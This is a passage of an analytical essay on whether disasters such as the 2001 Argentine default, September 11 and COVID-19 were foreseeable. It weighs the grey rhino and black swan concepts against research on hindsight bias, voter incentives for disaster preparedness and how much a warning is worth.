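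The advice to make an imperfect move is less convincing. Wucker's example is New Coke, the reformulated cola that customers hated. Coca-Cola brought back the old recipe and ended up with a larger market share than when it launched New Coke. But a soft drink company can reverse a mistake in a few months, and many decisions about large dangers are much harder to undo.

She also sorts grey rhinos into kinds and described four of them to Jaye (a reader on Goodreads counts nine "configurations" in the book). A charging rhino needs attention right away. A recurring rhino, such as seasonal flu or a financial bust, has happened before, so people have some idea how to handle it. A meta-rhino is a structural weakness that makes other threats harder to deal with, and her main example is a corporate board whose members all have the same background. With an unidentified rhino, people are not sure what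 the problem is. Her example is artificial intelligence, which she said in 2017 would certainly disrupt job markets, though the nature of the changes was unclear.

These kinds don't all fit her own definition. A meta-rhino is more a cause of neglect than a neglected threat. An unidentified rhino fits even less well, because a danger that nobody can yet describe is hardly obvious. "Grey swan" would be a better name for it.

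### Argentina, stage by stage

The Argentine default of 2001, which started Wucker thinking about neglected threats, fits the stages only roughly. The bankers who phoned her were not in denial, at least in private, and they had a diagnosis: creditors had to accept a loss. They were stuck in muddling because they would have lost their jobs for saying so publicly. Then Argentina defaulted on roughly $100 billion and its currency collapsed. Action came last, when most creditors accepted around 30 cents on the dollar.

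The diagnosis came while people were still muddling, and it didn't help. Different people were also at different stages, as Wucker says of the 2008 crisis, in which borrowers, lenders and policymakers each saw a different problem. It therefore makes little sense to ask which stage "the market" had reached.

The case also suggests that silence was reasonable for the bankers, because speaking up risked a large personal loss, while the losses from a default would fall mostly on their employers and investors. Creditors had a similar problem, because each would do best by holding out for full payment while all the others accepted a loss. Some investors profited from the crisis. Porchlight Books describes funds that bought Argentine debt cheaply after the crisis hit, refused the country's offer, and got better terms after 14 years of lawsuits.

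### Predictable surprises

Twelve years before Wucker's book, Max Bazerman of Harvard University and Michael Watkins covered much of the same material in *Predictable Surprises* (2004). They define a predictable surprise as an event that catches an organisation off guard even though its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate it. They give four criteria: some people know about the problem, it is getting worse, it is likely to become a crisis eventually, and decision-makers give it too little priority to prevent serious damage. Irons (2006) judges government agencies against four such traits in *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise*.

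In *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006), Bazerman lists what the US government knew before September 11. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, and in 1994 hijackers had tried to crash an Air France plane into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 the government learned of a failed plot to hijack eleven airliners and to crash a light plane full of explosives into CIA headquarters. Official reports had also described lax screening at airports. Bazerman accepts that nobody knew, and arguably nobody could have known, that terrorists would use four airliners against New York and Washington. He argues that the government could have predicted an attack that exploited weak airline security, and he estimates that sealing every cockpit door beforehand would have cost about $1 billion.

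This is better evidence of what officials could have known than Taleb or Aon offers. But Bazerman picked these items after the attack, and he doesn't say how many other plots and warnings in the same files came to nothing, so hindsight bias is an obvious worry. *Predictable Surprises, by Bazerman and Watkins* (2005), a review of the book, criticizes it for resting its argument largely on two examples, aviation security and the collapse of the energy company Enron.

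Bazerman and Watkins sort the causes of neglect into three groups:

- **Cognitive.** People expect their own future to be unrealistically good, judge blame in their own favour, discount the future too steeply, prefer the status quo, and neglect dangers they haven't vividly experienced. They also mind harm they cause more than harm they allow. Bazerman cites an experiment by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron about a disease expected to kill 10 of every 10,000 children. Many participants refused a vaccine that would itself kill fewer than 10.
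- **Organisational.** Before September 11 the FBI, the CIA, the aviation regulator and others each held some of the relevant information, but preventing such an attack was nobody's specific job. Leaders also get little reward for averting a disaster that the public never knew was coming.
- **Political.** A small group with a lot at stake can outweigh a large public that cares only a little. Bazerman's examples are the oil and car industries, which he accuses of using donations, lobbying and deliberate confusion to delay action on climate change.

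They also ask which step of a response failed: recognising the threat, giving it priority, or mobilising resources against it. Bazerman thinks the Clinton administration recognised the danger to aviation, because Vice President Al Gore's commission had reported on it, but didn't give it priority. He thinks the Bush administration failed to recognise it. Identifying the failed step is more useful than applying a single label to a whole government, because it shows who would have had to do what differently.

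Bazerman and Watkins explain the causes better, but Wucker's stages add how people's responses change as the danger gets closer, including the panic that comes when they wait too long. She also proposes that obviousness itself breeds neglect, a cause that isn't on their list. She told Siddiqi that some Americans resist her idea because they assume that "if something is obvious, we must be dealing with it". If enough people assume this, a danger could go unattended *because* everyone can see it. The hypothesis is interesting, but an impression from talking to audiences is weak support for it.

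Both accounts assume that we can distinguish people who fail to notice a danger from those who notice it and don't act. Bazerman is less sure in Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), and thinks the truth is often "somewhere in the middle". Busy people see something they can't interpret, suspect it would be bad news, and don't look further. They can honestly say afterwards that they didn't know.

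### What voters reward

Taleb's imaginary legislator loses office for making airlines lock their cockpit doors. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether real voters behave like that. For the 3,141 counties of the United States, they combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending by programme and damage from natural disasters. They left out Alaska, which doesn't report votes by county. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants to households. Preparedness spending included flood control, planning for earthquakes and hurricanes, and training for firefighters.

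They then estimated an equation of this form for the share of a county's vote that went to the president's party:

vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share

The county effect accounts for anything permanent about a place, such as lying on a flood plain or always voting Republican. The year effect accounts for national conditions, such as a recession. The regression therefore tests whether the president's party does better in a county when spending there rises by more than it does elsewhere. Damage and spending cover the three years before the election and are measured as logarithms of dollars per person.

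Voters rewarded relief. The estimate of β₂ was 0.454, so raising a county's relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra put this at about $27,000 of relief per extra vote. For preparedness, the estimate of β₃ was −0.136 with a standard error of 0.104, which is not distinguishable from zero. Even the top of the plausible range, about 0.07, is less than a sixth of the estimate for relief.

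However, counties that had supported the president's party got more relief, about 1.8% more for each extra point of vote share. Healy and Malhotra control for the previous vote, but relief would still appear to win votes if presidents sent money to places where their support was about to rise anyway.

They also estimated that spending 1% more on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. The extra spending cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar saved $7.37. Preparations keep working in later cycles, although they wear out. Including those later savings, after allowing for wear and interest, raises the total to about $15 per dollar.

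The $15 figure is much less precise than it sounds. Given the standard error of the estimate, the saving in a single cycle could plausibly be from about $1.60 to $13. The $15 is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that the next project would probably return less. But they count only damage to property and crops, so the figure leaves out the value of lives saved. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* puts experts' estimates at $4 to $15. Preparedness is a good investment at any of these values, yet between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

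That allocation makes sense for a president who wants to win the next election. Apolitical's *How to be a good captain in the public sector* quotes the former congressman Barney Frank, who said during the 2008 financial crisis, "You don't get any credit for disaster averted".

In Healy and Malhotra's data, short memories don't seem to explain why voters ignore preparedness spending, because spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that a president started and finished within one term, and they ignored large projects as much as small ones. Who received the money did matter, since voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward preparedness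 that reached them personally.

A vivid disaster can change priorities for a while. In January 2005 experts called the flood danger in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The two polls asked different questions, so the real decline was probably smaller.

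### Do voters really not care?

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters want only disaster relief. They point out that Healy and Malhotra measured election results and did not ask voters what they wanted. In two large national surveys, Gilens and colleagues found that most Americans support more spending on prevention, even if it means higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Respondents preferred prevention to relief and rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention. Many brought up prevention in their own words before the survey mentioned it.

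Survey answers may not match how people vote, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. In a national database of ballot measures, they found that measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as others. They could find a pre-vote poll for only one of these measures, and it closely matched the result. They also reinterpret earlier work, including a 2021 survey by Bechtel and Mannino, who had written of mass opposition to investing in preparedness. Respondents to that survey were asked to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief, and the median respondent gave 48% to preparedness.

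Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters would like to reward prevention but rarely hear about it, whereas relief follows an event that the news has covered heavily. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) found that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. Legislators may therefore not publicise their work on prevention. Healy and Malhotra's own data provide slight evidence that voters reward prevention when they hear about it. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness, and it involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, gained 1.9 points more in those communities than elsewhere, although something else about the communities could explain the difference.

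The two sets of findings are compatible, because a survey that describes a candidate's record on prevention gives respondents the information that voters usually lack. If Gilens and colleagues are right, the remedy is to publicize prevention, and governments don't have to wait for voters to become more far-sighted. But until voters hear about prevention, a politician loses nothing by neglecting it.

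### The rhino in Chinese financial policy

Chinese officials have used Wucker's term more prominently than those of any other government. In 2017 the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, warned about both black swans and grey rhinos. Wucker told Jaye that investors took the mention of rhinos as a sign of a coming government crackdown on financial speculation, and shares in smaller companies fell by nearly 5%. In January 2019 President Xi Jinping warned of both himself. Siddiqi writes that his warning moved markets, and Wucker adds that the central banks of China and the Philippines have used the metaphor to frame financial risk. Her *Media kit* goes further and says the metaphor has "moved markets, shaped financial policies".

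The label clearly spread. Wucker's book was a number one bestseller in China, and the party newspaper and then the president used the term, which signals to officials what they should pay attention to. Its effect on share prices is harder to establish, because investors in 2017 were reacting to the prospect of a crackdown, and the same warning in ordinary language might have moved prices just as much. Most of these accounts also come from Wucker, who has an interest in the term's success.

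Showing that the label changed policy is even harder. Someone would have to identify a measure that officials would not have taken without the metaphor, and neither a speech nor a fall in share prices can establish that. Wucker suggests, more modestly, that the government used the term to prepare people for hard decisions by telling them that something worse would follow if nobody acted. This is plausible. If she is right, a danger the government publicly calls a grey rhino may soon stop being one, since she told Jaye that grey rhinos are things people talk about but don't do anything about.

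### How probable is "highly probable"?

Wucker calls a grey rhino "highly probable" but rarely gives a number or a deadline. She told Jaye that it is generally a case of "not if but when", which is also true of a white swan. Without a deadline, "highly probable" rules out very few threats. Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 is very unlikely in any one year but likely over a century. A finance minister planning next year's budget could reasonably call such an epidemic improbable, but an engineer designing a hospital to last a hundred years could not.

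Her own forecasts have the same problem. In 2019 she told Siddiqi that her three biggest grey rhinos were economic inequality, the side effects of loose monetary policy, and climate change. All three are serious, but they are long processes with no date or size attached, so it is hard to say what would prove her wrong. She comes closest to addressing this when she asks how fast a rhino is coming and how much damage it will do, which at least points to a time limit. She also told Jaye that she offers a way to ask the right questions, not a clearly outlined plan.

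Another weakness in her evidence is that she mostly starts from disasters and looks back for warnings. Larsson complains that she never gives strong reasons for her framework and that the later chapters are full of loosely connected stories. For example, she told Jaye about a friend who ran a private equity firm and had reviewed its disappointing investments. He found that "every single one" had shown warning signs before the purchase, such as a chief executive's drunk driving or domestic violence. But he had reviewed only the failures. Suppose the firm had made 100 investments, of which 20 failed, and that 40 of the successful chief executives had similar records. Then two thirds of the companies with warning signs would have done well, even though every failure had shown them.

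Wucker said that a federal regulator had ignored 700 whistleblower complaints about sales tactics at the US bank Wells Fargo before the scandal broke. Ignoring so many is hard to excuse. But to judge how clear the warning was, we would also need to know how many complaints the regulator received about banks that turned out to have done nothing wrong.

Wucker did write about some cases before the event. She reported the Argentine proposal in 2001, and she published a paper urging Greece to restructure its debt before it did so. Greece also matters because a threat that people avert leaves no crisis to count. Porchlight Books' reviewer makes this point about the book's opening story, in which Glenn Labhart, the chief risk officer of the energy company Dynegy, failed to stop a $25 billion bid for Enron but got a clause into the deal that gave Dynegy Enron's most valuable pipeline when Enron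 collapsed. If he had stopped the bid, the reviewer remarks, nobody would have heard of it. A collection of famous grey rhinos will therefore make people look worse at handling obvious dangers than they are.

Wucker's best response to this problem is her comparison of Argentina with Greece. She told Kalb (2016), in *Q&A with Michele Wucker*, that the two countries' numbers were similar, so the difference in outcome might show what early action achieved. But this is a single comparison, and the countries differed in other ways. Greece shared a currency with many of its creditors, whose governments had their own reasons to prevent a collapse.

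Healy and Malhotra could account for averted disasters better because they had thousands of counties to compare. They could not observe the floods that a levee had prevented, but they could see that damage fell, on average, after a county received more preparedness funding. No comparable dataset exists for national debt crises, which are too few and too different from one another.

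## How can one tell whether an event was foreseeable without relying on hindsight?

A list of famous disasters leaves out the warnings that came to nothing, and its readers already know how each story ended. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, which psychologists call "hindsight bias". Anyone who calls a catastrophe obvious may be showing this bias, even while trying to avoid it. A sound judgment therefore has to rest on what people wrote before the event and on how often similar warnings were wrong.

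### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments with students in Israel. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes how the students read about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. The Gurkas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave fighters in mountains where the British could hardly find them. The students then estimated the probability of four outcomes. One group knew nothing about the result. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence saying that a different outcome had happened, so three of those groups got a false ending.

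| Outcome | Average estimate, no ending given | Average estimate, told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Every ending looked more likely to the students who believed it had happened. Only one ending could occur, but the figures in the last column add up to 171%, so the four groups can't all have been right about how predictable their ending was.

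Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using this passage, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, readers who were told an ending rated it more likely than readers who weren't, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled its odds. The proportional increase was largest for endings that had seemed unlikely.

Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who thought the Gurkas had won and 4.3 among those who were given no ending. Investigators face the same problem after a catastrophe, because they know which memos turned out to matter. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote in her study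 of Pearl Harbor that a signal "is always crystal clear" after the event.

Some of the increase could be sensible, since people learn from outcomes. In *Recollection Bias and the Combat of Terrorism*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2005) give the example of someone who puts the chance of a terrorist attack at 0.5% a month. If an attack then happens, that person should raise the estimate for the following month to about 5%, but the attack can't change what they believed the month before.

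Fischhoff's other two experiments tested whether people can set aside an ending they already know. In the first, he told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it, and the reported ending still gained 9.2 points. In the second, students guessed how others who didn't know the ending had answered. Those who had read an ending gave it 8.7 points more than those who hadn't. People who know an ending overestimate what they would have known without it. They also overestimate what others knew, and this mistake matters most when they judge officials.

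The bias also appears in memories of real events. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they thought had occurred. Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2005), in *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*, followed a representative sample of Americans from late 2001 to late 2002. Participants' estimates of terrorism risk changed over the year, but they didn't recognise the change, and an intensive procedure for correcting their memories failed.

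### How strong is the bias?

Hindsight bias is modest on average. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a similar average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of people who don't. The 2004 paper also found larger effects for general-knowledge questions than for real-world events or case histories, so the averages may overstate the bias in judgments about catastrophes.

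Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants, and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no reliable difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. The third attempt, from 2024, also failed, but like the Brazilian study it looked at symptoms of depression, and the two may overlap.

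Hindsight bias alone probably can't make a rare catastrophe look obvious. In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling people that an ending had happened multiplied the odds they gave it by at most 3.5. The same increase would turn a 2% chance into about 7%, which is still far from obvious. The selective search for warnings, already a weakness in Wucker's and Bazerman's evidence, probably does more to make catastrophes look obvious afterwards.

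Even so, the bias makes "it was obvious" unreliable testimony. Even a well-intentioned person can't tell how much of that impression came from knowing the outcome. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, although helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might help.

### Four tests

Medical News Today (2005) quotes Fischhoff's advice to people who judge past decisions, which is to look for historical records and not to rely on memory. Four tests put that advice into practice:

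- **Dated warning.** Did anyone warn of this class of event in a document that is older than the event?
- **Stated odds.** Did the warning give a probability or a time range?
- **False alarms.** How many similar warnings came to nothing?
- **Power to act.** Could the people responsible have done anything about it, given what they knew and the authority they had?

A dated warning shows that an event of that kind was conceivable, so it rules out the black swan label for anyone who saw and understood it. It doesn't show that the event was likely. "Terrorists may attack" is compatible with almost any probability, and a writer who warns of everything will eventually be right. The stated odds therefore matter. A forecast of "likely by July" can turn out wrong, unlike one of "sooner or later". The odds also help distinguish a grey swan from a grey rhino.

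The false-alarm test measures how much a warning was worth, but it is the hardest test to carry out because nobody holds inquiries into disasters that didn't happen. The power-to-act test is about responsibility more than foresight. An agency that receives a good warning can foresee an event yet lack the legal power or practical means to prevent it.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose that 2% of a certain kind of threatening situation end in disaster. Warnings come before 90% of the disasters, but they also come in 30% of the situations that end harmlessly. Out of 1,000 situations, 20 end in disaster, 18 of them after a warning. The other 980 end harmlessly, but 294 of them also produce a warning. Disaster therefore follows only 18 of the 312 warnings, or about 6%.

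The general formula, with p for the base rate, h for the share of disasters that follow a warning and f for the share of harmless situations that produce one, is

P(disaster | warning) = hp ÷ (hp + f(1 − p)).

The warning is informative, because it raises the probability of disaster from 2% to 6%, but no disaster follows 94% of warnings. Somebody who studies only the 20 disasters will find a warning before 18 of them and may conclude that almost every disaster was obvious. But an official who received the warning beforehand would have been right to think that the disaster probably wouldn't happen. Despite the warning, the disaster doesn't meet Wucker's definition of a grey rhino, because it was not "highly probable".

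With the other numbers unchanged, fewer than about 1.8% of harmless situations would have to produce a warning for a single warning to make disaster more likely than not. Several independent warnings can also do this. In this example each warning triples the odds, so two raise the probability of disaster to about 16%, three to 36% and four to 62%. But four reports that repeat one rumour provide no more evidence than a single report, and officials often can't tell whether the reports they have are independent.

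An official might still have been wrong to ignore the warning, since even a 6% chance can justify an inexpensive precaution. But the mistake would have been neglecting an unlikely danger rather than failing to see what was about to happen.

### The class and the particular event

Whether an event was foreseeable also depends on how one describes it, because every added detail lowers its probability. Suppose officials put the chance of a large terrorist attack within a year at 20%. If one in ten such attacks would use airliners as weapons, and every month is equally likely, the chance of an airliner attack in a given month is 0.2 × 0.1 ÷ 12, or 1 in 600. The officials could consider a large attack a serious possibility and still be right to think an airliner attack in a particular month very improbable.

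This makes it easy to choose a description that supports the verdict one wants. Someone who wants to blame the officials can speak of "an attack", and someone who wants to excuse them can list the flights, the targets and the date. It is fairer to use the broadest description that is still specific enough to act on. An airline can't act on a warning of "an attack somewhere", but a warning that hijackers may force their way into cockpits is enough to justify stronger doors, even if the airline doesn't know which flight or which morning.

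The tests therefore tend to conflict. There are usually plenty of dated warnings about broad classes of event, but they often give people little to act on. A warning about the particular event would give people the most to act on, but such warnings almost never exist.

### Ducks and swans at the Federal Reserve

In *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a US Federal Reserve Board staff paper, Barth and Schreft (2025) classify events by how much damage they do and how well people understood them beforehand. An event with low or moderate consequences is a "duck", however well people understood it. An event with large consequences is a white swan if it was a known known, a grey swan if it was a known unknown, and a black swan if it was an unknown unknown.

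Barth and Schreft distinguish white, grey and black swans by how each affects experts' models of the world. After a white swan, the models still work. After a grey swan, experts keep the models but adjust the numbers. A black swan shows that the models were missing or badly wrong. Swans become lighter with experience, because people learn from the first event of a kind that others are possible, and learn from repetition how to handle them. They call the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 a grey swan and the Fukushima disaster of 2011 a white one, because people had by then built the lessons of Chernobyl into their models. Their definition of a white swan is narrower than Taleb's, since experts must be able to estimate the event's probability.

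Barth and Schreft are concerned with shocks to the whole financial system. They classify defaults by countries that default repeatedly, such as Argentina, as ducks, because markets expect them and the disruption is largely contained. By that standard, the Argentine default that gave Wucker the idea of the grey rhino was not disruptive enough to count as a swan of any colour.

Barth and Schreft also reject Taleb's view that the label depends on the observer. They go by the common understanding, so an event can be a black swan even if a few people had imagined it. September 11 qualifies although the attackers had planned it. A single label is convenient for a regulator, who needs one policy for everybody. But different groups can have different understandings. The public and the government's counterterrorism staff had very different ideas about al-Qaeda in the summer of 2001, and Barth and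 Schreft give no rule for deciding whose understanding counts. Their standard is also looser than the definition they give elsewhere, which describes a black swan as an event that nobody had even conceived to be possible.

To classify an event afterwards, they offer a diagnostic tool with five features:

| Feature | Black swan | Grey swan | White swan | Duck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government intervention | Large-scale | Targeted | Minimal | None |
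| News coverage | Almost constant for an extended period | Extensive but shorter | Brief | Top story for a week or so |
| Coordination between authorities | Major agreements and new bodies | Targeted changes | Limited changes | None |
| Private companies | Whole industries reorganise | New ways to hedge the risk | Updated practices | Business as usual |
| Legislation | New and far-reaching | Repairs to earlier laws | Interest but no new law | Little or no interest |

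No single feature is necessary or sufficient to classify an event, so the user looks for the column that fits best. The user also allows for when the event happened, since a medieval plague, for example, could not have had television coverage. September 11 fits the black swan column well. The White House had an Office of Homeland Security within days, Congress passed the Patriot Act the following month, and a new government department followed a year later. Governments shared intelligence on a new scale, and companies developed new security and surveillance products.

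All five features describe how people reacted, but whether an event is a black swan is supposed to depend on what they knew beforehand. A strong reaction is some evidence of surprise, because people who expected an event should have less to change afterwards. But it can also result from the amount of damage, or from long neglect, as with California's flood-control vote after Hurricane Katrina. A neglected grey rhino can lead to the same laws, headlines and new agencies as a black swan, so we can't use the tool to tell them apart.

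Barth and Schreft classify the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center as a grey swan because of "the limited scope of harm". The bombers parked a van in the garage under the North Tower and hoped to topple it onto the South Tower. The explosion killed six people, but the tower stood, which Barth and Schreft attribute to the van's position and the tower's construction. If the van had been parked elsewhere and the towers had fallen, the same reasoning would make the bombing a black swan, although people would have known just as much beforehand. In Barth and Schreft's own grid, the amount of harm separates ducks from swans and does not determine a swan's colour. They also call the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003 grey because of its small scale.

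Barth and Schreft's discussion of Chernobyl is better because it at least rests on a judgment about knowledge. They accept that the reaction was large enough for a black swan but call the disaster grey because people learned relatively little that was new. Anyone who relies on the five features alone risks the reverse of hindsight bias, inferring from the size of the upheaval that nobody could have foreseen it. Barth and Schreft want to persuade regulators to prepare for surprises of every kind, and the five features may be a good enough rough tool for that, but they can't settle whether a particular official should have been surprised.

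### The four tests on September 11

Taleb calls the attacks of September 11, 2001 a black swan, as do Barth and Schreft. The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, later used mostly documents and interviews to reconstruct what the government had been told that year, so there is a good deal of evidence to apply the tests to. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the Commission's report, covers the months before the attacks.

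Officials had many dated warnings before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The president's daily intelligence brief contained more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden between January 20 and September 10. On March 23 Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, told the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, that he thought there were terrorist cells in the United States, including al-Qaeda cells. The August 6 brief was headlined "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It mentioned activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks", including surveillance of federal buildings in New York. The people who read this could clearly conceive of an al-Qaeda attack inside the country.

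The clearest statement of the odds came on June 28, when Clarke wrote to Rice that new reports continued to convince him and analysts at four agencies that a major attack or series of attacks "is likely in July". His warning gave a rough probability and a deadline but no place, and most of the specific threats that summer concerned targets abroad, in countries such as Saudi Arabia, Israel and Yemen. On July 2 the FBI told police forces and other agencies that it had no information indicating a credible threat of an attack in the United States, but that it couldn't discount one. The August 6 brief gave neither a probability nor a date, and President Bush later told the commission that he had read it as historical.

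Insurance prices are another record of what people believed at the time. Before the September 11 attacks, according to Viscusi and Zeckhauser, Chicago's airports had $750 million of insurance for a premium of $125,000. If the insurers expected at least to break even, they put the chance of a total loss during the policy at no more than 1 in 6,000. Afterwards the airports could get only $150 million of cover, for $6.9 million, which was about 276 times as much per dollar of cover. Part of that increase may reflect insurers' alarm and their recent losses, but hindsight can't have affected the earlier price. Memory is much less reliable. When Viscusi and Zeckhauser surveyed students at Harvard and the Wharton School between 2002 and 2004, more than half said their estimate of the risk of an attack was no higher than it had been before September 11. Some of them may have thought that better security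 had brought the risk back down.

Many reports didn't come true as described. On May 24 alone, officials dealt with alleged plots in Yemen and Italy and a possible cell in Canada. A man walked into the FBI with a story about attacks on London, Boston and New York. Officials worried particularly about July 4, but it passed uneventfully, as did the rest of July, which Clarke had warned about. The deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, questioned the reports, and bin Laden might have been testing how the United States would react.

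In mid-July, reports began to indicate that the plans had been delayed for perhaps as long as two months, which would have meant mid-September. This is easy to pick out as a good forecast only because the attack came when it did, and in July it was one report among many. The commission's list is also selective, since its staff went looking for material on al-Qaeda. Each daily brief contained six to eight articles, so if the president received a brief every day, only 2% or 3% of the articles were about bin Laden.

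Nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from this, partly because some apparent false alarms may have been warnings of real attacks that were then prevented. American and foreign agencies moved against al-Qaeda cells in 20 countries that summer, and the commission thinks these operations may have averted attacks on two or three US embassies.

**Power to act.** Officials used their power much more abroad than at home. The US military raised its alert to the highest level in six countries, the Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain, and the embassy in Yemen closed. Officials from the immigration service, the aviation regulator and other domestic agencies heard about the threat on July 5, but they understood that they couldn't send warnings to their field offices. On July 19 the acting head of the FBI told his field offices to have teams ready to collect evidence after an attack, but he didn't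 ask them to find out whether anyone was planning one. The National Security Council held no meeting about a strike in the United States in response to the August 6 brief. The commission concludes in *The System Was Blinking Red* that the domestic agencies "never mobilized" and had neither direction nor a plan.

Officials could have done more without knowing the details. Sealed cockpit doors, which Bazerman proposed, work against any hijacker who needs the controls. It is harder to say whether it was reasonable to demand them in August 2001, because officials would have had to choose them over precautions against truck bombs and embassy attacks, threats that the same reports mentioned. A ban on parking near federal buildings would have seemed just as sensible, but it wouldn't have stopped the September 11 attacks.

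| Test | A major al-Qaeda attack somewhere | An al-Qaeda attack inside the United States | These four flights on September 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated warning | Many | Yes, especially on August 6 | None that gave the flights and the date |
| Stated odds | "Likely in July" | Only that it was possible | None |
| False alarms | Many, though some may have been averted attacks | Several uncorroborated reports | No similar warnings to count |
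| Power to act | Yes, and officials used it | Yes, but agencies had no plan | Only through general precautions |

The black swan label fits the right-hand column for nearly everyone except the attackers. It doesn't fit the other two columns for the officials who received the warnings. These officials thought a major attack somewhere was likely, but because they took the threat seriously and acted, it wasn't a grey rhino. An attack inside the United States was a grey swan for them because they knew it was possible, but nobody had told them how probable it was.

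Calling the domestic attack a grey rhino would require a document in which someone with authority rated it probable and then failed to act on it. The closest example is Clarke's May 29 message to Rice, in which he wrote that when the attacks came, "as they likely will", officials would wonder what more they could have done. But he expected those attacks mainly on Israeli targets and possibly on American facilities, and he spent the summer pressing others to act.

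## Was COVID-19 a white swan, a grey rhino or a black swan?

Most people who have applied one of these labels to the COVID-19 pandemic accept that experts had warned of something like it. They disagree mainly because they are labelling different events. Some mean a deadly pandemic, others this particular coronavirus at the end of 2019, and others the shutdown of much of the world's economy in spring 2020. These events were foreseeable to very different degrees. The evidence is easier to check than for September 11, since many of the warnings were public from the start.

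### Warnings before 2020

Mothership's *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb says Covid-19 pandemic not Black Swan event* reprints a passage from Taleb's 2007 book. In it, he argues that more travel will make epidemics more acute, because a few successful germs will dominate and spread much more effectively. He saw "risks of a very strange acute virus spreading throughout the planet". Taleb later said that he had been describing the danger, not predicting an event. That seems fair, because the passage explains how a pandemic could happen but gives no probability or date. However, the book's prologue lists epidemics, alongside fads and fashions, among the things that follow black swan dynamics, so a reader in 2007 could have concluded either that a pandemic would be a black swan or that it would not.

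Politicians warned of a pandemic too. An article in The Conversation by the head of a Canadian disaster research institute mentions speeches by President Bush in November 2005 and President Obama in December 2014. A week before Donald Trump took office in January 2017, the outgoing administration briefed his aides on an exercise about a fictitious outbreak of H9N2 influenza.

These warnings did not include probabilities, but Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in the public health journal article *Pandemic risk*, cite an estimate, from a model built for insurers, that an influenza outbreak on the scale of 1918 has a 0.5% to 1% chance of occurring in any year. They estimate that influenza pandemics would, on average, kill 720,000 people and cost the world about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income. Most of that expected loss comes from rare, severe pandemics.

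The article's historical data also give a rough estimate of how often milder pandemics occur. Since the 1700s, six influenza pandemics had each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, equivalent to 2 to 6 million people in 2017. Six in roughly three centuries is about one every fifty years, or a 2% chance each year. COVID-19 was deadlier than these but milder than the 1918 influenza. The World Health Organization (WHO) later estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Anyone who read the article in 2017 could therefore have put the chance of a pandemic that bad at between 0.5% and 2% a year.

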